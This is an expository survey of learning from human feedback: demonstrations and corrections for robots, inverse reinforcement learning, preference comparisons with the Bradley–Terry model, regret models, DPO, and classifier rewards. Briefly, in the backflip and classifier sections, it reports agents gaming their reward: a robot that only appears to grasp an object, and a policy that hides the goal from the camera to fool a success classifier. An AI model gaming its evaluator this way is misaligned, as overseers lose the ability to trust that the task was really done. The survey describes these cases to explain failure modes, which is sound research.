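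In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both expert demonstrations and corrections on a two-armed robot folding clothes. The robot succeeded in 34% of attempts with 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% with 120 hours. Another 40 hours brought no improvement (82%). In a second experiment, three rounds of corrections raised a policy's success rate from 58% to 74%, 82% and then 93%.

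Xu and colleagues conclude that, beyond 120 hours of demonstrations, the remaining failures come from situations that only the robot gets into, so more demonstrations cannot fix them. The figures fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the corrections started from a different policy, which was trained on ten sub-tasks and scored 58%, well below the plateau. They also don't report how many hours the corrections took, so their results can't show which kind of data is the better use of an expert's time.

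In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), a model pretrained on robot demonstrations could not fold a cardboard box at all, and ten more hours of demonstrations of that task raised its performance to only 24%. The policy had learned the sequence of steps but could not make the small adjustments needed, so the researchers collected corrections in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours. The share of each round in which a person controlled the robot fell from about 30% to 15%, and they describe the corrections as crucial to the robot's eventual performance.

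Tests that compare equal amounts of data are more informative. *DreamVLA* (2026) started with a policy trained on 200 trajectories for a simulated humanoid and added 600 more, either through three rounds of DAgger or as further expert demonstrations. On two of the four tasks, success stayed at 0% with the extra demonstrations but rose to 54% and 18% with DAgger. On the other two, success was 6 and 12 percentage points higher with DAgger. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also found that corrections beat the same number of extra demonstrations across four tasks for robots with many-jointed hands. On a fifth task, turning a marker within the hand, a person could not take over.

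Corrections don't always help. In one real-robot comparison in *BEE* (2026), imitating the operator's corrections made the policy worse. The effect of corrections can depend on what other data is used in training. The box-folding researchers had recorded their demonstrations inside a cage and their corrections without one. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, because it could pick up on the change of surroundings instead of the skill. They got better results by mixing the corrections with earlier data and the rest of each corrected attempt. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) compared training on whole corrected attempts with training on only the takeovers, using two tasks, folding a box and hanging a jacket. After two rounds, average progress through the task was 80% with whole attempts and 70% with only the takeovers.

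### Late takeovers

A person watching a robot may look away, or wait to see whether it recovers. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the person steps in just before the crash, the robot learns from the recording to avoid trees, but it may not learn to stay on the path.

To measure the effect of timing, they trained a simulated humanoid on three equal-sized sets of takeovers, with a program acting as the expert. The trained policy's average reward was 4,165 with prompt takeovers, 3,714 with moderately late ones, and 3,343 with very late ones.

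To fix this, they have the expert rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from "a minor mistake" to "already crashed". The ratings let the software compare short stretches of behaviour. A stretch that led to a takeover must have been worse than one that did not, provided the expert was at least as slow to step in. A network learns from these comparisons to estimate how bad any action is. The policy then copies the expert where the expert acted, and elsewhere avoids actions that the network rates as bad.

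With people as the experts, the method worked best on a simulated motorway, where they took over about 2,200 times. The trained car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, against 85% for ordinary human-gated DAgger. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the lateness ratings with an equal number of human comparisons between clips, the rate was 83%. At a simulated junction the benefit was much smaller (40% against 45%), and the car completed the turn no more often. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a physical robot, where rating lateness may be harder.

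### Expert transcripts for language-model agents

Fine-tuning a language-model agent on transcripts from an expert, whether a person or a stronger model, is also behavioural cloning. Foster and colleagues point out that language models already train on the same logarithmic loss.

Errors compound here as well. If a coding agent edits the wrong file, that mistake stays in its context for the rest of the attempt. If the expert always opened the right file first, no transcript shows how to notice and undo the error. Ross and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in 2010. Their program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each predicted letter to help predict the next. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. Of its earlier predictions, the program used only the previous letter, which limited how far an error could spread, whereas an agent's next command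 depends on its whole history.

Language models meet some of the conditions for the narrower gap, since they choose from a fixed vocabulary and use the same network for every word. But the expert must also be consistent, and people usually aren't, because they can carry out the same step in many ways. Foster and colleagues also trained a small language model to close brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the expert's behaviour becoming more complex with length. For language models, the counterpart of a correction is to let the agent begin a task, have the expert continue from the point where the agent went wrong, and train on the continuation.

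### Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations to infer a reward instead of copying the expert's actions. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, trains a policy on it, and compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's. It then adjusts the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores higher, and repeats until the two are close. Because the agent practises in the environment, it encounters its own mistakes during training, and Zhang and colleagues write that the resulting policies are often more robust than cloned ones. But most versions solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. A later method, generative adversarial imitation learning, avoids this by training a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to produce actions that the classifier can't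 distinguish from the expert's.

Demonstrations alone don't determine the reward. A person who carries a cup the long way round a table might be avoiding something, or might have planned badly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) explains that many combinations of goal and skill fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm has to assume something about how people act. Its method learns how behaviour relates to reward from a dataset in which the rewards are already known, which someone has to build first. It can then infer goals even from poor demonstrations.

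Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied demonstrations that leave out part of the goal. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The recordings can't show whether the distance was unimportant or the person was too busy to control it. In their system, the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulation and a user study with a real arm, the requested demonstrations recovered the intended reward better than undirected extra ones.

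### Whether imitation can exceed the expert

A policy trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its demonstrations. Amin and colleagues write that it can at best match them, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) makes the same claim about humanoid robots in shops, but this is a good rule of thumb rather than a strict limit. The bounds above limit only how far a clone can fall below the expert. Suppose an expert has an independent 10% chance of slipping at each step of a ten-step task, and any slip ruins the attempt. The expert succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. A clone that always takes the expert's most frequent action at each step never slips, so it succeeds every time.

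This works only for random slips. If the expert always does something badly, the clone will copy it. Speed is a common example, and Amin and colleagues found that corrections don't solve it, because a person who takes over to prevent a disaster can't also improve the overall pace. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), a robot trained with cloning and corrections succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts across three tasks. After further training on the outcomes of its own attempts, it succeeded in 55 of 60, and its successful attempts were 30% to 48% shorter. But a faster pace doesn't always require a reward. On one of the tasks, opening a microwave, simply running at a fixed double speed gave about 151 successes an hour, compared with 132 after the outcome training, although higher fixed speeds were generally less reliable.

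Zhang and colleagues describe a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself and beat an earlier program that had started by imitating human experts. The two programs differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't prove that the human games did any harm, but it shows that an agent can do without demonstrations when practice is easy to arrange and the reward is exact.

### Showing the agent where to explore

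Go also gives a beginner feedback from every game, because someone wins even when both players move at random. A robot that has never folded a box faces sparse rewards. If a task requires ten decisions with four options each, and only one sequence works, random attempts succeed about once in a million tries, so success labels would teach the robot almost nothing. A comparison could identify the less bad of two failures but not what the robot should have done next, whereas one demonstration shows the whole correct sequence.

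Imitation can give the agent a starting policy, which judgments of its own behaviour do not, and even a weak one can be enough. In *Pixel-UMI*, the first policy, trained on recordings of people doing the tasks themselves, got only 7% of the way through a task on average. But without it, successful demonstrations on the robot would often have been difficult to collect. Each round of corrections then took the robot further into the task, so the next round could address failures at later stages.

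Amin and colleagues also started training their robots from demonstrations. Corrections then mainly fixed large mistakes and got the robots past points where they were stuck, while reinforcement learning from the success labels made finer improvements. The full method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on espresso-making and varied laundry.

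## Training from comparisons between two behaviours

When an agent can practise extensively, people can train it without demonstrating anything. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, agents began by moving at random and learned only from people's comparisons of short clips, without access to the true reward. Much of the later work follows the same procedure or removes one of its parts.

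### The procedure

1. Run the current policy and store its trajectories.
2. Cut pairs of clips from the trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and show both clips to a person.
3. Record whether the person prefers one clip, calls the pair a tie or can't tell.
4. Fit the reward model to the recorded choices.
5. Train the policy on the rewards that the model predicts.
6. Return to step 1 with the improved policy.

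A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards the pairs that a person couldn't judge.

People label comparisons less often as training goes on. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, so that the reward model was usable from the start. The labelling rate then fell to half its initial value by 2 million steps and to a quarter by 6 million. Later comparisons cover situations that only a better policy reaches, and agents trained only on early labels sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which kept old clips of clumsy play from outweighing newer ones.

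The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, with about 37% of the data held back to check for overfitting. The software puts the three outputs on a common scale and averages them. It prioritises pairs on which the networks disagree.

### From choices to a reward

The reward model scores single steps, but a person judges a whole clip. To connect the two, let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the same sum for clip B. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

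P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is 50% when the totals are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the networks to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

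loss = −[μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A)]

where μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse holds if they chose B, and both are ½ for a tie. Suppose the predicted totals are 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The model then expects a person to choose A 73.1% of the time. If the person does choose A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the person chooses B, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313, and training lowers A's total and raises B's. A tie costs the average of the two, 0.813, and training pulls the totals together.

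People also press the wrong key now and then, even when the answer is obvious. The plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the gap between the totals is large, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the example, this only lowers the 73.1% to 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 70.8%, but the correction matters more when the gap is larger. If the totals differ by 10, a single wrong answer adds 10.0 to the loss under the plain formula and only 3.0 under the corrected one.

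A single choice between two clips doesn't show which of a clip's 25 steps made it better. The reward model learns this from many comparisons, because a step such as missing the ball appears mostly in clips that people reject.

Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't show whether the model has added a constant to the reward at every step. If it adds 5, both clips gain the same amount and the predicted preferences stay the same. This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, but it can change what the agent does if an attempt ends when the agent reaches a goal. An agent that loses 1 point per step hurries to the goal, but if the constant turns that loss into a gain of 1 point, the agent stays away from it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that learning from comparisons failed catastrophically in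 small grid worlds of this kind unless they corrected for the constant.

Christiano and colleagues instead gave every attempt a fixed or unlimited length. This also removed a hint about the task, because ending an attempt when the robot falls over gives away that falling matters. They normalised the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread so that they could use the learning algorithm's ordinary settings.

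### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a reward, but hid it from the agents and used it only to evaluate them. In the Atari games, they blacked out the on-screen score. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

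On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, although it was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the program, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers think this is because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, as a good shaping bonus would. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as the program's, except on one task with a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. The instructions for that task told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

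The seven Atari games were harder. With labels from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but did not match it. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game usually performed about as well as agents trained on the same number of program labels, or slightly worse. They often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer program labels.

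In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outscored one trained on the true reward with a similar learning algorithm. Enduro's reward comes from passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration. But people also preferred clips in which the car was only making progress towards passing. Each result from human labels comes from a single run, so the small differences deserve little weight.

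In further experiments, performance dropped sharply when the robots' reward models learned from the same number of labels on single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their viewing time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

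People find it easier to compare two behaviours than to score each one consistently. To test whether comparisons also work better for training the reward model, the researchers trained it on the exact total reward of each clip instead. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their signs, neither kind of label was consistently better.

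### The backflip

All of these tasks already had a reward, so agents could be trained on them without human judgment. In the best-known demonstration of the method, a simulated one-legged robot called the Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the movement, a behaviour that had no existing reward. A person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the person saw about 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1% of the policy's experience.

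For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their code multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that rises with its height, backward slide and the work done by its joints. The robot learned to flip with this reward, but OpenAI described the result as "a lot less elegant". The formula has no term for landing upright, although a person watching a clip can easily see whether the robot does.

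The backflip is good evidence that a person can specify an unusual movement through comparisons alone, but very weak evidence that comparisons are better than a written reward. The researchers made the comparisons, wrote the competing reward and judged which flip looked better, all for one movement on one simulated robot. Someone with more time, or more practice at writing rewards, might have written a better one. The reported times, two hours to write the reward and one to make the comparisons, also leave out the work of building the comparison system, which is worthwhile only if people use it for many tasks.

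Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, but changes in the background confused it. The researchers supplied these labels too, and less expert judges might do worse. After one robot learned to position its hand so that it merely appeared to grasp an object, OpenAI warned that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

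### What people judge when they compare

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. In Enduro, people also gave the agent credit for catching up with another car, before any reward had arrived. Knox and colleagues argue that people usually compare behaviour this way, by judging how good the agent's decisions were, including where those decisions left it.

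Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips contain −2 points, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split, although nearly everybody would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues replace the sum with *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the most reward that the agent could still collect from situation s. If actions have predictable results,

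regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end))

where R is the reward in the clip. Both clips start at V* = −5. The first ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in the formula in place of reward, and the sign reversed because less regret is better, the probability of preferring the first clip is 98%.

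To test this on people, the researchers taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, and then asked them to compare short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses mean that the summed-reward model typically gave a probability of about 54% to the choice a person made, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model fits people's choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

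With between 18 and 90 preferences, policies trained with the regret model took near-optimal routes more often than those trained with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal routes. The summed-reward model reached that level only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected purely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

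Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Preferences based on summed reward may not be enough. For example, a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 points and losing 10 is worth accepting, but one with equal chances of winning 9 and losing 10 is not. Someone who compares only the outcomes, and never makes a mistake, will rank winning above not playing and not playing above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show which gamble is worth accepting.

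If the common assumption is wrong, the 2017 method still works partly because regret with its sign reversed equals R + V*(end) − V*(start). This is the summed reward plus a potential-based shaping bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward model trained on preferences based on regret can therefore still guide the agent well, even if its designers misinterpret its scores.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful for a difficult game or an unfamiliar robot. The learning algorithm also has to re-estimate V* whenever the learned reward changes, and the first methods for doing this had been tested only in simple grid worlds. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), calls the summed-reward model "rarely accurate" for clips but says that regret does not describe all human preferences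 either.

An alternative is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught groups of ten people to compare routes by summed reward or by regret. Both groups' answers moved towards the model they had learned. The regret group's answers produced near-optimal policies more often than an untrained group's answers did, but the summed-reward group's answers led to comparatively poor policies. The effect of regret training disappeared when people learned the method in one game and used it in another, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the cause. Rewording the question alone helped in some settings.

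The instructions to labellers are therefore part of the method. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to judge only events they saw, and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. This comes close to asking which clip has the higher total reward, and it may have made their formula fit better than a vaguer question would have.

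### Learning without a reward model

The two-stage approach requires a reward model, a policy, and up to two networks that estimate future reward. Errors in the reward model carry over into the other networks. Several methods avoid this by training on the comparisons more directly.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed the reward model but kept the reinforcement learning. Many algorithms train a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. For a given policy, this total is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, so the reward is

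r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

averaged over the possible next situations s′. If the Q-function values an action at 10 and the next situation is worth 9, then with γ = 1 the implied reward is 1. The method puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the Q-function on people's choices. It also penalises large implied rewards, because the undetermined constant could otherwise grow without limit. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on one walking task fell from about 60 to 5.

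Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on eight sets of recorded behaviour with real human comparisons. It scored higher than their own well-tuned reward-model system on two sets, within 5% of it on four, and clearly lower on two. Its results also varied less from run to run. It used only about 20% fewer parameters than that system, but less than a tenth as many as an earlier system whose reward model was a large transformer. They acknowledge that learning can be less stable, because the implied reward keeps changing along with the policy.

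Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed the reinforcement learning as well. Their method starts from the regret model and a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In that version, how much worse an action is than the best policy's behaviour depends directly on the probability that the best policy gives it:

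A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Here A* is the negative of the regret for one action, and α sets how much variety counts. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace regret in the preference formula. Each clip gets the score

L = α(log π(a₀ | s₀) + γ log π(a₁ | s₁) + γ² log π(a₂ | s₂) + …)

and training makes the preferred clip's score higher than the other's. The result resembles behavioural cloning with bad examples as well as good ones. Nothing has to estimate V*, which was the main obstacle to using the regret model.

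Hejna and colleagues tried this on six simulated manipulation tasks. When learning from images, the new method took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for a system with a reward model. When the data included a comparison for every possible pair of clips, the new method did better on four tasks and tied on a fifth. With only one comparison for every two clips, the systems were about equal on most tasks.

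The test conditions favoured the method somewhat. A program labelled the clips according to regret, as the method assumes, and comparing every pair among 2,500 clips gave about 3 million comparisons. Results were mixed on four smaller problems with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. The method scored 109 against the reward-model system's 89 on one problem, and 48 against 72 on another. Because there were so few human labels, the researchers first trained a network to predict people's choices between whole clips, then used it to label more data. This network was not strictly a reward model, but it meant that the method again relied on a learned model to judge behaviour.

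### Direct preference optimization

Language-model developers adopted a related shortcut. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training looks for a policy π that earns a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, π_ref, which is the model before this stage of training. A number β sets the price of moving away. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy under this objective satisfies

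r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

so the reward can be read off from how much more probable the answer has become. The term Z(x) is very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and people compare two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train the policy with the loss

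−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Before training, the policy equals the reference model and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ is then 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.693, which gives a predicted preference of 67% and a loss of 0.405.

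The method, usually called DPO, needs no separate reward model and does not generate new answers during training. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used algorithm. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. This was impressive for a simple method that Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned, but one summarisation task cannot show which approach is generally better.

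*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO can learn from answers written by any model, but that no theory guarantees a higher reward when the loss falls. In the example above, if training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to an eighth of its original value, the loss is again 0.405, even though the model is now less likely to give the answer people preferred. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared.

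A separate reward model can score those new answers, and the policy can learn from the scores. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three studies that suggest training on the model's own fresh answers often works better than training on a fixed set. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), DPO did consistently better when it ran in rounds, with new answers and labels each time. A separately trained preference model also judged new answers more accurately than the reward implied by the DPO policy. According to theoretical work reviewed in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), the two approaches can reach equally good policies if the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. When they are not, the two approaches have different sources of error, so neither is always better.

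DPO also treats a complete answer as a single action. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of their method in which each clip is one step long and both clips start from the same situation. DPO's original setting fits less naturally with an agent that searches the web and reads files, because such an agent takes many actions and receives results from the outside world between them.

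### Comparisons in recent systems

Developers of language-model agents have nevertheless applied DPO to whole transcripts, largely to save money. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained an agent for long research questions this way to avoid the cost of reinforcement learning with live searches. The system made several attempts at each task, and each of the two highest-scoring attempts was paired with each of the two lowest-scoring, which gave about 21,000 pairs in total. Comparing whole transcripts shows which attempt was better, but not which search or command made the difference.

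In robotics, the Bradley–Terry formula remains common, but the judge is increasingly a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. In *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), such a model first provides rough guidance for exploration and then compares the robot's attempts. The system averaged an 88.9% success rate on manipulation benchmarks, 23.3 percentage points above the methods it was compared with, and learned three tasks on a physical two-armed robot. But each query takes substantial computation, and the models often give no preference when two images are hard to tell apart, so Wu and colleagues had to select pairs that differed visibly.

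Such a model can also rank several images at once. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, 2026) trained reward models on these rankings with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. On simulated manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on pairs, so rankings are a reasonable substitute when they are convenient to collect.

In projects that still use human judges, long tasks can make it hard to say which attempt is better overall. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, people struggled to choose between a robot that moved toast with its fingers, which was unhygienic, and one that used the spatula but dropped the toast. They found it easier to compare attempts on one criterion at a time, and used 41 different labels for the criteria on this task. Each judgment took about 50% longer when people gave only one per pair, because they had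 to watch two videos for a single answer.

The project also had to replace the last stage of the 2017 procedure, because algorithms such as PPO need more practice than a physical robot can provide. Its policy learns to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores on the various criteria as an extra input. During deployment, the operator requests high scores, and can change the robot's behaviour without retraining by requesting different ones.

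Across four real-world tasks, with 20 attempts per method on each, this beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. The evidence that separate criteria caused the improvement is more mixed in simulation, where the researchers could match the number of judgments exactly. When the robot sorted two objects, success was 84% with separate criteria and 79% with overall preferences, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. On a task that required both speed and the right choice of peg, the robot completed about 60% more placements in the same time with separate criteria. Separate criteria seem to help most when the recorded attempts are good in different ways and the best behaviour combines those strengths.

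## Training from success and failure labels

A success label records whether a single attempt is good enough, whereas a comparison records only which of two attempts is better. For many household tasks, a person can label an attempt from a photograph, for example by checking whether a mug is on a coaster.

A robot's training run produces tens of thousands of camera images, far too many for a person to label. Singh and colleagues wanted to avoid installing sensors for every new task, so they trained a classifier to do most of the labelling. The classifier is a network that takes an image and outputs the probability p that it shows a success.

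### A classifier as the reward

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The user supplies photographs of successful outcomes, such as a mug standing on the coaster. Nobody has to operate the robot for this.
2. The classifier learns to tell these photographs from the images that the robot's camera records during its own attempts.
3. The robot practises, and its reward at each step is the logarithm of p.
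4. At fixed intervals, the software shows the user one recent image and asks whether it shows a success.
5. If the user says yes, the image joins the success examples. Training then continues from step 2.

An image with p = 0.9 gives a reward of log 0.9 = −0.105, and an image with p = 0.1 gives log 0.1 = −2.303. The reward is never positive, so the robot does best by reaching images that the classifier is almost certain show success and staying there. The logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, so the robot gets partial credit for progress, as it would from a dense reward.

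Neural networks can spoil this if their output jumps from "failure" to "success" over a tiny change in the image. Singh and colleagues smoothed the output with mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images, so that a blend of 70% success and 30% failure gets the target 0.7. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but made pushing a mug slightly worse.

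A classifier trained only once, on examples of success and failure, may wrongly classify situations unlike any of those examples as successes when the policy reaches them. Step 2 prevents much of this by adding everything the robot has seen to the failure examples. An earlier method did the same without asking the user anything, and it sometimes needed thousands of success images to avoid overfitting. With the yes answers in step 5, a much smaller collection is enough.

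### Asking about the likeliest successes

Software that can ask only a few questions usually asks about the cases where a classifier is least certain, which here means p close to 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well, so their software instead asks about the image with the highest p since the last question.

Suppose the classifier gives p = 0.5 to an image of the mug at the edge of the coaster, and p = 0.98 to one where the gripper hides the coaster from the camera. The rewards, ln p, are −0.693 and −0.020, so training pushes the policy towards hiding the coaster. The 0.98 is a false positive, and the policy will exploit it until somebody labels the image a failure. Labeling the 0.5 image would also make the classifier more accurate, but on a state that training favours less.

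False negatives do less harm than false positives. If the classifier gives a real success a probability of only 0.1, the robot misses a chance to learn from it, but doesn't learn to fool the classifier. Failures are also much easier to find than successes for most tasks, so asking for a label on an uncertain image will often just add another example of failure.

### Results on a real robot

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed robot arm that received only small camera images and no joint measurements. They supplied 80 success images for each task. They also tested three versions with parts removed. One used the answers but did not count all visited images as failures, another counted visited images as failures but used no answers, and the third used a fixed classifier.

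| Task | Questions | Robot time | Full method | Answers only | Visited images only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The user answered a question every two to five minutes, and the answers covered less than half a percent of the robot's steps. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so the rates are rough estimates, but the fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

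The cloth task also included, for comparison, a hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its final position. With that reward, the robot moved the gripper straight to the right place without draping the cloth. In the bookshelf task, the success images showed books in different slots. A single target photograph would have tied the robot to one slot, but with these images it usually chose the slot nearest to where it started.

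Singh and colleagues contrast their 50 to 75 questions with the roughly one thousand comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used in simulation. The two counts come from different tasks, so they cannot show that labels are more efficient. The simulated robots had to learn continuous movements such as running, over millions of steps, whereas the arm had to reach a particular result within 25,000 steps and used a newer algorithm that learns more from each step. The bookshelf task also used 80 success images, which brings its total human input to 155 pieces. A classifier that judges single images could not have taught the backflip, because a robot that has just landed looks like one that never jumped.

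### Labels and comparisons on the same driving task

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test in a simple racing game. The car scores 10 points for each new piece of track and loses 1 point for each step on the grass or kerb. The researchers used this score only to evaluate the cars that learned from human feedback.

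To let the car learn without having accidents, the researchers first trained a network on 600 recorded games to predict what the game would do next. A person then drove inside this learned simulator for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes. Only clips from those drives were labeled and compared. The trained car chose its actions by simulating many possible sequences and picking the one with the highest predicted reward.

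For each frame, the person chose from three labels instead of two: "good" for reaching new track, "unsafe" for touching the grass or kerb, or "neutral" for staying on track the car had already covered. A label took 1.66 seconds on average, and a comparison between two short clips took 7.09 seconds. The best model trained on labels needed 2,205 of them, which took 61 minutes, and the best model trained on comparisons needed 500, which took 59 minutes.

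After the first 20 minutes, comparisons produced considerably better driving than labels for the same answering time. The researchers did not report a significance test for this difference, but they did test labels against comparisons with added safety reasons. That version drove more cautiously and scored lower than plain comparisons, but it still clearly beat labels (p = 0.0002).

Part of the gap may be specific to this task. The pieces of track were hard to see in the learned simulator, so the person often had to guess from the accelerator and the approaching bends whether the car had reached a new piece. To make a comparison, the person only had to see which car had gone further. Comparisons could also give credit for taking a sharp bend well, which no label covered.

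### Adding safety reasons to comparisons

Plain comparisons between clips had no obvious effect on how often the car drove on the grass. To change this, Kazantzidis and colleagues had the person first say whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, the software recorded it as the preferred clip. If neither was, it recorded a tie. The person chose between the clips only when both were safe.

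The two kinds of preference then had different targets in training. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the target for the preferred clip is normally 1. The researchers kept that value when safety decided the preference and used 0.75 when the person chose between two safe clips. A larger gap between the clips' total rewards always reduces the loss when the target is 1, but with a target of 0.75 the loss is lowest when the preferred clip's total is higher by log 3, or about 1.1, and increases if the gap grows further. The reward model therefore learns to separate safe from unsafe driving more strongly than fast from slow.

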